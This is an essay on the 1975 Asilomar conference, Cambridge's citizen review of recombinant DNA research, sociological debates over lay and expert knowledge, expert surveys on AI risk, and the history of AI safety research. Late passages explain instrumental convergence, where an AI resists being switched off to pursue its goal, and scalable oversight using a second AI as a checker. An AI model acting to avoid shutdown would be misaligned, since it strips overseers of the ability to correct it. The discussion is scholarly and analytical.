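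Eight people eventually served, led by Daniel Hayes, a businessman and former mayor. The others were a nun who worked as a hospital secretary, a structural engineer, a former councillor, a neighbourhood activist, a public health nurse, a doctor certified in infectious diseases, and Sheldon Krimsky, a Tufts University academic sympathetic to Science for the People. Newspapers called them a citizens' panel, but some members had relevant knowledge, and the doctor probably knew more about infection than most of the molecular biologists at Asilomar.

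The board's task was also narrow. Sullivan asked it whether P3 research might harm public health in Cambridge. It could hire consultants, see laboratory plans, and request reports from Harvard and MIT. Its members worked for about five months as what Krimsky called a "citizen court" and reported in January 1977.

The board recommended allowing P3 research under the NIH guidelines with extra precautions, the most important being that every P3 experiment should use at least an EK-2 strain. Dalton reported in *DNA, Eventually* that the board took this idea from a University of Michigan study. Hayes said it would "put one more caution on the experiment, at not much trouble to the researcher." The board also wanted universities to monitor the health of people working in these laboratories. According to the National Library of Medicine, the rules that followed required safety training and seats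 for technicians on the universities' biohazard committees.

The board's reasoning was less consistent than its recommendations. Scheffler writes that its members wanted proof that the research was safe "beyond all reasonable doubt". But *One city's concern*, a press report from February 1977, reports that they concluded that neither the risks nor the advantages were properly known. If they had required proof beyond reasonable doubt, they should have recommended a ban. Instead they accepted an uncertain risk and recommended some extra precautions, as many expert committees do.

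The board declined to judge what it called "philosophical issues", which it considered outside its task. But it said that decisions about such risks should not be left to "the inner circles of the scientific establishment". It also thought its members had an advantage over scientists because they did not have to worry about colleagues losing grants.

George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, said the board had done an excellent job of educating itself. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported it, was also impressed. His only reservation was that the extra rule would make P3 safe enough for work that normally needed P4. Ackermann thought a ban would not stop the research, because scientists would "do it in their basements in Belmont". Dalton recounts in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that on 7 February the council voted down Vellucci's amendment for a complete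 ban and then adopted the recommendations unanimously.

The moratorium had lasted seven months. It had little effect on Harvard, whose P3 laboratory would not be ready until at least May. MIT's laboratory was ready, and Baltimore complained to the university that the city forbade experiments the NIH allowed, writing, "We need to be cloning now."

The episode is encouraging but limited evidence about lay judgement. The board understood a difficult subject, satisfied people on both sides, and did not panic. But later events cannot show whether its extra rule was wise, because laboratories elsewhere followed the weaker federal rules and did not cause an epidemic either. The board's task was also restricted to public health, so the episode does not show how citizens would have handled the questions that Asilomar left out.

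### What happened to the Cambridge rules

A five-member Cambridge Biohazards Committee took over. In December 1977, former members of the review board advised it on monitoring the research, as Dahl (1977) reported in *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals*. In 1978 the city accidentally repealed the rules the committee was supposed to enforce, and by 1979 the committee had lost so many members that it could barely function. Nobody seems to have noticed the repeal until 1980, when Biogen, a new biotechnology company, wrote to ask about the rules.

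Biogen chose Cambridge because it wanted to be near Harvard and MIT and because neighbouring cities seemed unpredictable. One of its executives wrote, roughly, that the battle had already been fought in Cambridge. The company helped the city revive and extend its rules. During the talks, the revived review board found that many buildings near Biogen's site used leaking wooden sewer pipes more than a century old, and Biogen promised to sterilise its waste before releasing it. The board's finding drew on lay knowledge, or at least local knowledge, which an NIH committee could have lacked even if it understood E. coli K-12 in great detail.

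Another company, the Genetics Institute, tried to settle in neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules on recombinant DNA. About 200 residents came to a meeting, and a city alderman asked how people there should feel about a technique that had frightened scientists five years earlier. The company gave up on the site, opened in Boston, and soon moved to Cambridge.

By 2024, ninety communities in the Boston area had their own rules, and the area had the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies. Scheffler argues that the rules helped the industry, because banks and investors wanted assurance that local opposition would not stop a project halfway. He makes a persuasive case that the rules did not drive companies away, but it is less clear how much they attracted them, since companies had an obvious reason to be near Harvard and MIT anyway.

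### The critics' case against Asilomar

Krimsky wrote one of the first histories of the controversy, *Genetic Alchemy* (1982). Yi places him among the critics who thought the conference had treated risk too technocratically and left out ethical and social questions. Other members of the radical science movement emphasised motives, pointing out in Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts* that publications, jobs and reputations depended on doing the experiments quickly, so researchers could honestly judge the risks differently from other people. This is a reason for outsiders to check what scientists conclude, but it doesn't show that the conclusion was wrong. Some of the scientists who first raised the alarm also had careers at stake.

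Susan Wright, a historian of science, focused mainly on how the rules were relaxed. In *Molecular Politics* (1994) she argued that the reassuring consensus of the late 1970s rested on a narrow question, whether K-12 could cause an epidemic, and that officials and scientists treated the answer as if it covered most of the hazards. Commercial competition and the fear of legislation made them more eager to do so. Congress considered several bills but passed none, which left private companies free of federal rules on recombinant DNA. Scheffler reports that Wright called this a "non-decision". Her account usefully corrects the idea that the rules were relaxed only because of new evidence, although the evidence about K-12 was good and has held up.

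Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha blame the narrow agenda for the later protests, boycotts and trade disputes over GM crops, which they say reopened all the subjects that Asilomar had excluded. They quote Senator Edward Kennedy's complaint that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." They also object to Berg's 2008 praise of the conference for letting geneticists "push research to its limits" without endangering public health, because it implies that researchers may do anything that is not dangerous by their own definition.

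A broader meeting in 1975 probably would not have prevented the later quarrels, although they closely match the list of subjects that Asilomar excluded. European hostility to GM crops owed a great deal to BSE and to Monsanto's conduct in the 1990s, and a farmer who objected to patented seed would probably still have objected if someone had raised patents at Asilomar. The better argument for a broader meeting is that it would have given governments twenty years' notice of what people would object to.

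In *Remembering the Future*, his 2015 chapter on the legacy of Asilomar, Hurlbut argues more generally that the Asilomar model lets scientists say both what is at stake in a new technology and when the public may react to it. If scientists announce that a technique is still too primitive to worry about, a citizen who worries looks ignorant. By the time they announce that it works, the research has too much momentum to stop easily.

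The Cambridge case partly supports him. Scientists had a great deal of control over when people found out about Harvard's laboratory, but much less over what happened next. When a reporter asked about the laboratory in 1976, the city manager saw no need to get involved because nobody had raised a health issue. The council became interested only after some biologists had publicly broken with their colleagues. But once Vellucci knew about the laboratory, he reacted without waiting for permission, and the city's public health powers allowed him to intervene.

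### Later Asilomars

Scientists have often returned to the Asilomar model. In 2010 researchers met at Asilomar to propose principles for climate engineering experiments, and in 2017 AI researchers and others drew up a list of principles there. In 2015 a group that included Berg and Baltimore called for a moratorium on inheritable changes to human genes, which the new CRISPR technique had made much easier. The American national academies then organised an international summit, with Asilomar as a guiding precedent. Its main subject was human genetic alteration, which the organisers of the 1975 conference had kept off the agenda.

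Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls before birth. Most of his colleagues condemned him, but only after the twins had been born, and it was a Chinese court that sent him to prison.

Some people who attended Asilomar later doubted that anyone could repeat it. In 2000, scientists, lawyers and historians met there for the 25th anniversary. The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar* observed that regulating biotechnology had not become any easier, and several participants thought biologists now had too many commercial interests to agree on a voluntary pause. Berg wrote in 2008 that scientists from publicly funded institutions should work with the public on regulation as early as possible, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated a field.

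For the 50th anniversary in 2025, Imperiale and Casadevall called the guidelines a "remarkable success story", while acknowledging that people had long questioned whether the conference included everyone it should have. In a more critical essay in *Science*, excerpted on the website of the Center for Genetics and Society, Hurlbut argued that self-regulation may win public acquiescence for a time but has ultimately produced "reactive distrust".

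The people of Somerville distrusted the Genetics Institute, but the alderman's question suggests another reason for it. He had noticed that the scientists had been frightened and now said they weren't, and he did not complain that they had kept the public out of Asilomar. Scientists who warn the public early and later change their minds will face distrust even if they invite everybody.

The fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar, "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology", had a broader agenda than the original. It included biological weapons and organisms designed to live outside the laboratory, both of which the 1975 organisers had left out.

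## The case for leaving risk to experts

Paul Berg thought the 1975 Asilomar conference worked because it kept to risks that specialists could address, though critics object to that narrow agenda. If the biologists had also taken on weapons, patents and altering human beings, they might have ended the four-day meeting without agreeing on any laboratory rules.

Berg's view is part of a wider case for leaving risk to experts. Collins and Evans add an argument about who counts as an expert. AI also provides a practical argument, because people who cannot test the systems cannot see some of their dangers.

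### What the absence of harm proves

No organism made with recombinant DNA is known to have escaped from a laboratory and harmed the public. Defenders of the Asilomar model can reasonably cite this record, but it is weaker evidence for the model than it seems.

Katja Grace (2015) wrote *The Asilomar Conference* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is concerned with risks from advanced AI. She examined whether the meeting was a useful precedent for preparing for those risks, and concluded that the dangers feared at Asilomar "appear to have been close to non-existent". If so, the biologists would have had the same clean record without the conference.

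The record by itself proves little about whether the rules worked, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose someone in 1975 thought there was a 10% chance that the technique was dangerous enough for careless laboratories to cause an outbreak by now, and that the new rules would prevent half of such outbreaks. Out of 100 possible histories, 90 are harmless with or without the rules, 5 end in an outbreak, and in 5 the rules prevent one. Since there has been no outbreak, the chance that the rules prevented one is 5 in 95, or about 1 in 19. Someone who had started at 50% would put that chance at 1 in 3 from the same record.

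The period after 1978 is more informative, because the NIH relaxed its rules substantially and there was still no outbreak. If the strict precautions had been preventing serious harm, relaxing them should have led to some. The danger was therefore probably small from the start, at least for the experiments biologists actually did.

The biologists may still have had good reason to worry. As Grace points out, people can sensibly prepare for a catastrophe they think unlikely, and many who urged caution never claimed that disaster was more likely than not. Scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known better, given the evidence they had.

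Grace also asked whether the precautions would have worked if the danger had been real. She thinks they would have helped somewhat, but the weakened bacteria that researchers developed turned out to be hardier than people had believed. Much would also have depended on the organism. Suppose one escaped about once a month, and better procedures halved the chance of an outbreak. That would be a real achievement for an organism that caused stomach aches, but for one that could destroy civilisation, it would delay the disaster by only about a month.

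It is even less clear what the biologists would have done if the whole field had looked too dangerous to continue. They did prohibit a few experiments, and Grace found that everyone seems to have respected the moratorium. But many of them wanted to get back to work, hoped to avoid government regulation, and believed that science should not be constrained. She could not tell whether a general sense of moderate risk, without strong evidence of danger, would have outweighed these motives.

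### A better defence of Asilomar

Asilomar's defenders make a stronger case when they discuss how the biologists acted under uncertainty. The biologists stopped some promising experiments for about seven months, then agreed on strict rules that they expected to relax as evidence came in. Grace lists this flexibility among the NIH guidelines' advantages over formal regulation. She is describing the scientists' point of view, but patients who needed insulin also had an interest in rules that officials could loosen once a danger proved small. A law passed in the alarm of 1975 might have taken far longer to change.

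The conference also made laboratories safer. Researchers had been moving into the field from other sciences without training in handling microbes, and their practices shocked more experienced colleagues. Berg and the Harvard geneticist George Church both told Grace that better physical precautions were among Asilomar's most important results. These precautions would have been worthwhile even without recombinant DNA. Berg also believed that scientists won a lot of public trust by publicizing the dangers of their own research, although participants had mixed feelings about their venture into public life.

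Berg's view that a narrow agenda helped has some support. Grace mentions an attempt to repeat the Asilomar process for stem-cell research, which apparently failed because the controversial issues were not scientific. Safer laboratory equipment won't reassure someone who thinks it is wrong to destroy a human embryo. But the example also limits what Berg's defence can justify, because specialists can settle a dispute by keeping to technical questions only when most people's objections are technical, or when the specialists have the power to ignore other objections for a while.

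Asilomar is also a poor precedent for dealing with distant dangers. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, said the participants spent little time on anything more than five years away, because experiments that were already possible gave them enough to do. Grace found no sign that they prepared specifically for any danger fifteen years away, as people worried about advanced AI were trying to do when she wrote.

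### Collins and Evans's third wave

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans accept most of what STS has found about science. In their 2002 paper on the "third wave", they complained that their colleagues had shown that people other than qualified scientists have useful knowledge, but not where that knowledge stops. They called this the Problem of Extension: "How far should participation in technical decision-making extend?"

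Collins and Evans divided the study of science into three waves, acknowledging that this was a simplification. In the 1950s and 1960s, scholars mostly tried to explain why science succeeded, and assumed that anyone with scientific training could speak with authority. From the early 1970s, second-wave scholars showed that scientists settle their disputes partly through social processes. This weakened the claim that scientists have special access to the truth, but it left STS unable to explain well why anyone should prefer a radiation ecologist's opinion on caesium to a bus driver's. Collins and Evans proposed a third wave that would ground authority in experience instead.

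Their main category is contributory expertise, which means enough skill in a field to contribute to it. They distinguish it from interactional expertise, which means knowing enough to hold an interesting conversation with contributors. A sociologist who spends years among physicists looking for gravitational waves may learn to follow their arguments and ask good questions without being able to improve the detector. Neither kind of expertise requires a certificate. Even in physics, the few people who can settle a difficult question usually have the same degrees as thousands of colleagues who can't. They differ in having done the relevant experiments or worked on the relevant theory.

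This led Collins and Evans to read Wynne's study of the Cumbrian sheep farmers differently. They refused to call the farmers' knowledge "lay expertise", because a layman is by definition not an expert. They saw the government scientists and the farmers as two small groups of specialists, though the farmers lacked credentials. In their view, the scientists should have learned from the farmers. Because the scientists would not, the farmers needed someone to put their case in scientific language, and Collins and Evans suggested a Greenpeace scientist or Wynne himself.

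They used a thought experiment to separate knowledge from rights. Suppose that just before Chernobyl a group of London financiers had bought the farms as a weekend retreat and kept the farmers on as managers. The financiers would have a claim to be consulted about the sheep because they owned them, but they would know nothing about grazing. The farmers would still have all their expertise, even though they had lost many of their rights.

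If Collins and Evans are right, the Cumbrian case supports looking harder for specialists, not involving the public at large in technical questions. Most members of the public should be no more welcome in a discussion of hill grazing than the financiers. The same applies to a Nobel Prize winner in chemistry, since Collins and Evans think that scientists outside their own specialism have no more authority than other citizens.

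They do exaggerate what the farmers knew. They credit the farmers with long experience of sheep on "(mildly radioactive) grassland" because the farms were close to the Sellafield nuclear site. But a farmer cannot see or smell caesium, and a lamb that has eaten it looks like any other. The farmers' knowledge of hill farming is still enough for the argument.

Experts will not necessarily exclude people without credentials. AIDS activists in San Francisco gained a say in how researchers tested treatments after learning the language of the science. When the French scientist Jacques Benveniste claimed that water could keep the biological effect of a substance no longer in it, scientists called in stage magicians, who know how people can be fooled. Collins and Evans see a danger that scientists will use magicians to avoid the slow work of testing a claim properly, but they think it reasonable to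 consult them when fraud is suspected.

### Two crashes in 1984

Collins and Evans used two deliberate crashes as examples to argue that their theory would sometimes call for less public involvement. They wanted to prevent anyone from dismissing the theory as politics in disguise.

In July 1984 Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board drove a train at high speed into a flask of the kind it used to carry spent nuclear fuel. The flask survived, and the board's chairman, Sir Walter Marshall, said of the television audience, "If they're not convinced by this they won't be convinced by anything." Other experts noticed that the board had taken the wheels off the wagon under the flask. The wheels could have dug into the ground and made the impact worse. There were also no rails beyond the point of impact, where they might have pierced the flask.

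That December, two American agencies crashed a remotely controlled Boeing 720 carrying 75 dummies and a new kerosene meant to reduce fires. Viewers saw the aircraft burn, and the newspapers called the fuel a failure. Experts were less sure that it had failed. The crash had been more violent than planned, and a steel pylon had entered one of the engines. Some passengers could have escaped, and unburned fuel had helped to cool the flames at first.

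Both crashes show that people who watch a technical test can easily misread it. They are weaker evidence against public participation, because the public only watched on television. The electricity board had staged a demonstration to reassure people, and it chose what they saw. A citizens' jury that had several days to question an independent engineer might well have found out about the wheels. Collins and Evans themselves note that the audience seemed unconvinced by Marshall, and they would have let environmental groups send their own experts to interpret the test.

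### Who sets the question?

Wynne (2003), in *Seasick on the Third Wave?*, and Jasanoff (2003), in *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies*, both objected that Collins and Evans treat the framing of the question as settled, even though someone has to decide what an issue is before anyone can decide who has expertise on it.

In his 2008 reply to Durant, Wynne denied that the extent of lay expertise had ever been his main concern. He argued that when people disagree with experts about a technology, they usually object that officials have reduced several concerns to the single question of how large a risk is, rather than that officials have shut them out of the debate on that question. In his view, calling such a dispute a "risk issue" brings back the deficit model.

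In the train crash example, whether a flask can survive a collision is a technical question that the public should leave to engineers who know about the wheels. But a family living beside the line may want to know why the country produces this waste, or why it has to pass their house, and expertise in flasks can't answer those questions.

Collins and Evans already allowed for such questions by separating a technical phase of decision-making, to which people contribute through their expertise, from a political phase, to which they contribute as citizens or as people with something at stake. People can take part in the political phase through a survey or an elected representative, but experts have to take part in the technical phase themselves because nobody can exercise a skill on someone else's behalf. The family beside the railway would have its say in the political phase, along with everyone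 else.

Wynne thinks the phases cannot be separated so neatly in practice. Scientists and officials make a political choice when they decide, as they work together, what is relevant. They then present the result to the public as if it were just science, so nobody has to answer for that choice.

Collins and Evans (2003) continued to defend the division in their rejoinder, *King Canute meets the Beach Boys*, published in the same issue. Collins, Weinel and Evans (2010) set out the division's political implications in *The politics and policy of the Third Wave*, where their main target was "technological populism". They wanted experts to ask and answer as many technical questions as is reasonable, and to give the answers as much exposure as possible, before anyone made the decision, which they said was always political.

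That is a reasonable protection against experts who want to make the final decision themselves, but it doesn't fully answer Wynne, whose complaint concerns what happens at the start. Collins and Evans had also left room for that complaint in their 2002 paper, where they wrote that someone must choose which fields are relevant before choosing the experts within them, and that they had "almost nothing to say" about that choice. They were mainly thinking of how to exclude astrology, which is easy compared with deciding whether a panel on sterile seed should include an economist, or a farmer who saves seed.

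The two sides could agree on more than their exchanges suggest. Collins and Evans's theory allows citizens to help set the questions before the technical phase begins, as well as judge the answers afterwards. Citizens who have helped to choose a question still have good reason to want a competent person to answer it. In a later chapter, Collins and Evans described their theory as an argument against both too much reliance on science and unlimited suspicion of experts.

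### Dangers that only testers can find

The practical argument for experts is particularly strong for some AI risks. Suppose a government wants to know whether a language model could help someone make a biological weapon. Ordinary users are unlikely to find out, because developers usually train the public version to refuse such requests. A tester needs a version without those safeguards, and must know enough biology to distinguish a correct instruction from a plausible one that would ruin the experiment. She may also be unable to publish what she finds, since a detailed account could help someone make such a weapon.

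In Collins and Evans's terms, a specialist who tests whether a particular model can help with a weapon has contributory expertise, and most other people don't. Their theory also excludes many people whom the public would regard as AI experts. A professor who designs faster chips, or a famous physicist who is worried about AI, has no special authority on that question.

Being the only people who can make certain measurements does not give testers the authority to decide which dangers to look for or how much danger is acceptable. Collins and Evans also think that when most of the public uses a technology, such as the car or the personal computer, its users have a form of contributory expertise, because they help to establish what it is for and whether it works. AI chatbots seem to belong in this category. Although a biologist is the right person to test whether a chatbot can help with weapons,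 a teacher may be a better judge of how it affects her pupils' essays.

### What 272 experts thought

Experts may be less narrow than their critics expect when they are asked about risk in a structured way. The best recent evidence is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Anonymity gives well-known experts less influence than they would have in a committee.

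The study ran in three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. The researchers gave them a list of 24 risks that an earlier project had compiled from 74 existing frameworks. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy.

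These five risks had the highest average severity, on a scale from 1 to 5, assuming that governments and companies took no additional measures:

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) |
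| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) |

The order within this list means little because the scores are almost the same. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophe. When they assumed that governments and companies would take practical, cost-effective precautions, five risks remained above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power.

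Three of those five risks are about the economy, the environment and the distribution of power, which would be surprising if experts always reduced risk to technical safety, as some versions of the STS critique imply. Saeri and colleagues conclude that technical safeguards on models cannot deal with concentrated power or inequality, which need measures such as competition policy and worker protections.

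The probabilities themselves deserve less confidence. The researchers describe them as a summary of what the experts believe, and warn that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with good forecasting records. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues. The financial threshold for catastrophe is fairly low, since a single bad hurricane can cost more than $100 billion, so a 20% chance of catastrophe is alarming but does not mean a 20% chance of a million deaths.

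For each risk, the experts also judged who was most exposed and who was responsible for dealing with it. They considered users and other affected people the most vulnerable, and assigned most of the responsibility to governments, regulators, standards bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI. One expert argued that affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk". Saeri and colleagues compare this with aviation and medicine, where passengers and patients bear the danger and engineers, manufacturers and regulators have to prevent it.

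The comparison with aviation is sound, and it supports expert management of technical safety. Asking passengers to inspect the engines would not make an airline more democratic. But making experts responsible for reducing risks does not give them the right to decide what counts as a risk. Passengers may still object to a new runway because of the noise, and an aircraft engineer has no special authority to overrule them.

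### Who counted as an expert

The survey included people from universities, companies, governments and campaigning or charitable organisations, with backgrounds in engineering, ethics and policy, but 79% of the experts were from Europe or North America and 68% were men. The researchers invited some of them directly, while others were nominated by colleagues or volunteered. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but the researchers say it did not influence how they collected or interpreted the data.

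The results were also broad largely because of the list of risks, which the researchers had chosen before the experts saw it. Such choices matter a great deal. For example, the experts had to rate the risk that AI systems might themselves suffer harm, but the scale described only harms to people, property, institutions and the environment. Many found the question hard to interpret, and three rounds of careful deliberation could not fix the scale. The researchers left the answers out of their main charts and warned readers not to treat the low scores as a sign that the risk was unimportant.

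Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job, such as at an AI laboratory, a government AI agency, a think tank or a university, or at least three substantial publications on AI risk or governance. These criteria are a sensible way to find people who study AI risk, but they would exclude a warehouse worker who had spent five years following schedules set by an algorithm and had learned exactly when it made the work dangerous. She might be one of the experts the researchers were looking for, if Collins and Evans's account of the Cumbrian farmers is right.

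## AI safety researchers as dissenters from mainstream machine learning

Many of the people who first worried about losing control of advanced AI would not have qualified for a survey of AI experts, because they had no relevant job or publications. One of the most influential had never attended high school. For years, leading machine learning researchers ignored or mocked them. STS scholars usually object when experts dismiss outsiders who have thought hard about a technology's dangers. AI safety is an awkward case for them, because these outsiders now have rich donors, jobs at the leading AI companies and the attention of governments.

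### From online forums to government institutes

Eminent scientists worried about advanced machines before AI safety was a field. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* describes a 1960 essay in which Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned that more capable machines were bringing "the dominance of the machine" nearer. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine better than people at designing machines would design a better one, which would design a better one still. Most AI researchers did not pursue the idea.

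In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer from outside machine learning, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He first wanted to build superhuman AI quickly, but soon decided that it would probably be disastrous unless somebody worked out beforehand how to give it the right goals. He and others developed the argument on mailing lists and blogs, and from 2009 on his forum LessWrong. O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* dates this movement to the 1980s and 1990s, which is too early, since Yudkowsky was a child for most of that time.

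Some academics shared the outsiders' concerns. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, recalls conference sessions on the singularity in 2009 and 2010, followed by a book of essays with short rebuttals by critics. In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which brought the argument to a much larger audience, including Elon Musk.

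Many machine learning researchers were unimpressed by warnings about the dangers of advanced AI. In 2015 Andrew Ng, one of the best known, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran an AI institute in Seattle, asked eminent AI researchers when superintelligence would arrive. More than nine in ten of those who replied said that it was over 25 years away or would never come. Etzioni announced that experts did not think it was a threat, although he had not asked them whether it was. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and the political scientist Allan Dafoe answered that people can expect a danger to be decades away and still want to prepare for it.

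The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 changed the debate over AI risk. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that the world should give the risk of human extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. LeCun, however, put the chance of such a catastrophe below 1%.

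By September the president of the European Commission had repeated the warning to the European Parliament. People who shared the worry were already working at the main AI companies, and some had founded one of them. Others joined the taskforce that became Britain's AI Security Institute. O'Sullivan notes that some taskforce members had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort.

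The people who began AI safety were outsiders to mainstream machine learning for about fifteen years, although they had a few distinguished allies throughout, but they are no longer outsiders.

### Boundary work on both sides

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn introduced the term boundary work in 1983. One of his examples was John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who gave popular lectures in defence of science. Tyndall emphasised that science was useful and rested on observation when he compared it with religion, but that it was theoretical and sought knowledge for its own sake when he compared it with engineering. Both descriptions were partly true, but Tyndall chose between them according to which rival he wanted to exclude from science.

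Critics of AI safety did the same kind of work when they called the intelligence explosion "the rapture of the nerds", which cast it as a religious belief that scientists did not have to answer. Eden reports that an American think tank called Musk and Stephen Hawking "fear-mongering luddites". He complains that such attacks delegitimised the whole debate and left the public unable to tell which objections were sound.

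But Eden draws boundaries too. He separates "pulp" versions of the idea, in which malevolent robots rise up as in the film *Terminator*, from scientific hypotheses about machines that harm people through indifference. He also compares the argument over AI to the "so called" debates on climate change, and says that experts agree much more than people think. The first boundary was helpful, because critics had attributed film plots to authors who rejected them. The climate comparison was much less fair, because climate scientists had decades of measurements, while nobody in 2016 had observed a superhuman machine.

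AI safety researchers also distinguish their field from AI ethics. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple definition of AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Under this definition, someone trying to stop a recruitment program from marking down women would be an AI safety researcher. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that AI safety researchers and organisations often think and talk about the field in ways that conflict with this definition, for instance by describing its goal as preventing catastrophes. A narrower definition helps a small field concentrate its efforts. It also helps determine who can get a grant for "AI safety", which matters more now that governments and donors fund it.

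### What AI experts knew in 2025

If machine learning researchers rejected AI safety after studying it, their judgement should carry a lot of weight. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to find out how much they knew about it. (P(doom) is slang for someone's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 answered. He asked how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from machine learning.

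Instrumental convergence is the tendency of intelligent agents with very different goals to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. An AI system told to book the cheapest possible flights cannot do so if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even though nobody gave it a desire to survive. A system meant to cure malaria would have the same reason. Much of the case for expecting advanced AI to resist human control depends on this idea.

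Another was scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than their supervisors. A programmer can check fifty lines of AI-written code, but not fifty thousand. She might ask a second AI to point out suspicious passages and inspect only those, though she would need some reason to trust the second AI.

Field found that 63% of the experts had either never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard of it but knew nothing more. The figure for scalable oversight was 58%. Field writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

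| Idea | Share of experts who did not know it |
|---|---|
| AI alignment problem (getting AI to pursue human values and interests) | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% |
| Empirical risk minimisation (a basic principle of machine learning) | 43% |
| Markov random fields (a kind of statistical model) | 41% |

The last two rows make the result less striking. Many experts did not recognise the name of a principle that most of them probably use, since training a model usually means adjusting it to reduce its average error on examples. They could also know an idea from AI safety without knowing its name. More people (51%) agreed that advanced AI would develop drives towards self-preservation than knew the term for the argument.

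Experts who knew instrumental convergence better were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in their answers. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it, which applies the deficit model to experts instead of the public. The causation could just as well run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

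Field's own experiment gives his explanation little support. He randomly gave each participant one of four short texts. Three warned about technological dangers, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention superhuman AI or existential risk. Participants' opinions barely changed, and he could not detect a difference in effect between the texts. Five minutes of reading is a weak test, but if ignorance were the main obstacle, one might expect the text by Stuart Russell to have had some effect.

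The sample is also small and probably unrepresentative. Only about one person in ten answered, and people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. That would make the respondents more familiar with AI safety than their colleagues, so ignorance of these terms may be even more common than the survey suggests. At most about ten respondents were AI safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship programme that supported the survey, so comparisons between them and other respondents are very rough.

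Although 43% of the experts thought that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. This is a considerable change since Ng's remark about Mars ten years earlier, though no equivalent survey from 2015 exists for comparison.

### AIDS activists and the language of science

In *The Construction of Lay Expertise*, the sociologist Steven Epstein (1995) describes another group of outsiders who gained a place in science: American activists who wanted to change how researchers tested AIDS drugs. They organised demonstrations of more than a thousand people, but also realised they could not criticise a clinical trial in detail without understanding it.

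Mark Harrington, who had studied German art and film and wrote film scripts, stayed up one night listing the words he needed to learn, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary for other activists. Brenda Lein took home a foot-high stack of papers and did not understand a word. After about ten readings, she concluded that medicine was a subculture like surfing, with its own lingo. Researchers who saw her mohawk and seven earrings expected her to know nothing, but once she spoke they often took her seriously, if reluctantly. A virologist recalled that he would have punished a medical student for giving a lecture like Harrington's first one to his committee, but said that Harrington had since become an important contributor.

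The activists also took sides in an existing argument among medical researchers over trial design. A "fastidious" trial, as the physician Alvan Feinstein called it, enrolls patients who are as alike as possible, so that other differences do not obscure the drug's effect. A "pragmatic" trial includes the more varied patients whom doctors actually see. Terry Sutton, an activist who feared going blind from an infection, could not join a trial because he had already taken another drug for it. He said that the demand for clean data "punishes people for trying to treat early". Activists also argued that patients desperate for a drug would lie to get into a trial, which would spoil the clean data anyway. Some statisticians agreed, and researchers began to admit a wider range of patients and let participants take other medicines.

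Like Harrington, Yudkowsky and his colleagues taught themselves a difficult subject, published outside the usual journals and found allies with credentials. They also benefited, as he did, when someone restated their concerns in the discipline's language. In 2016 researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which described problems such as how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase when doing so would let it clean faster. Machine learning researchers could work on this problem without having any view about whether AI could end the world. But the people who restated these concerns were already machine learning researchers, whereas the AIDS activists did much of the restating themselves.

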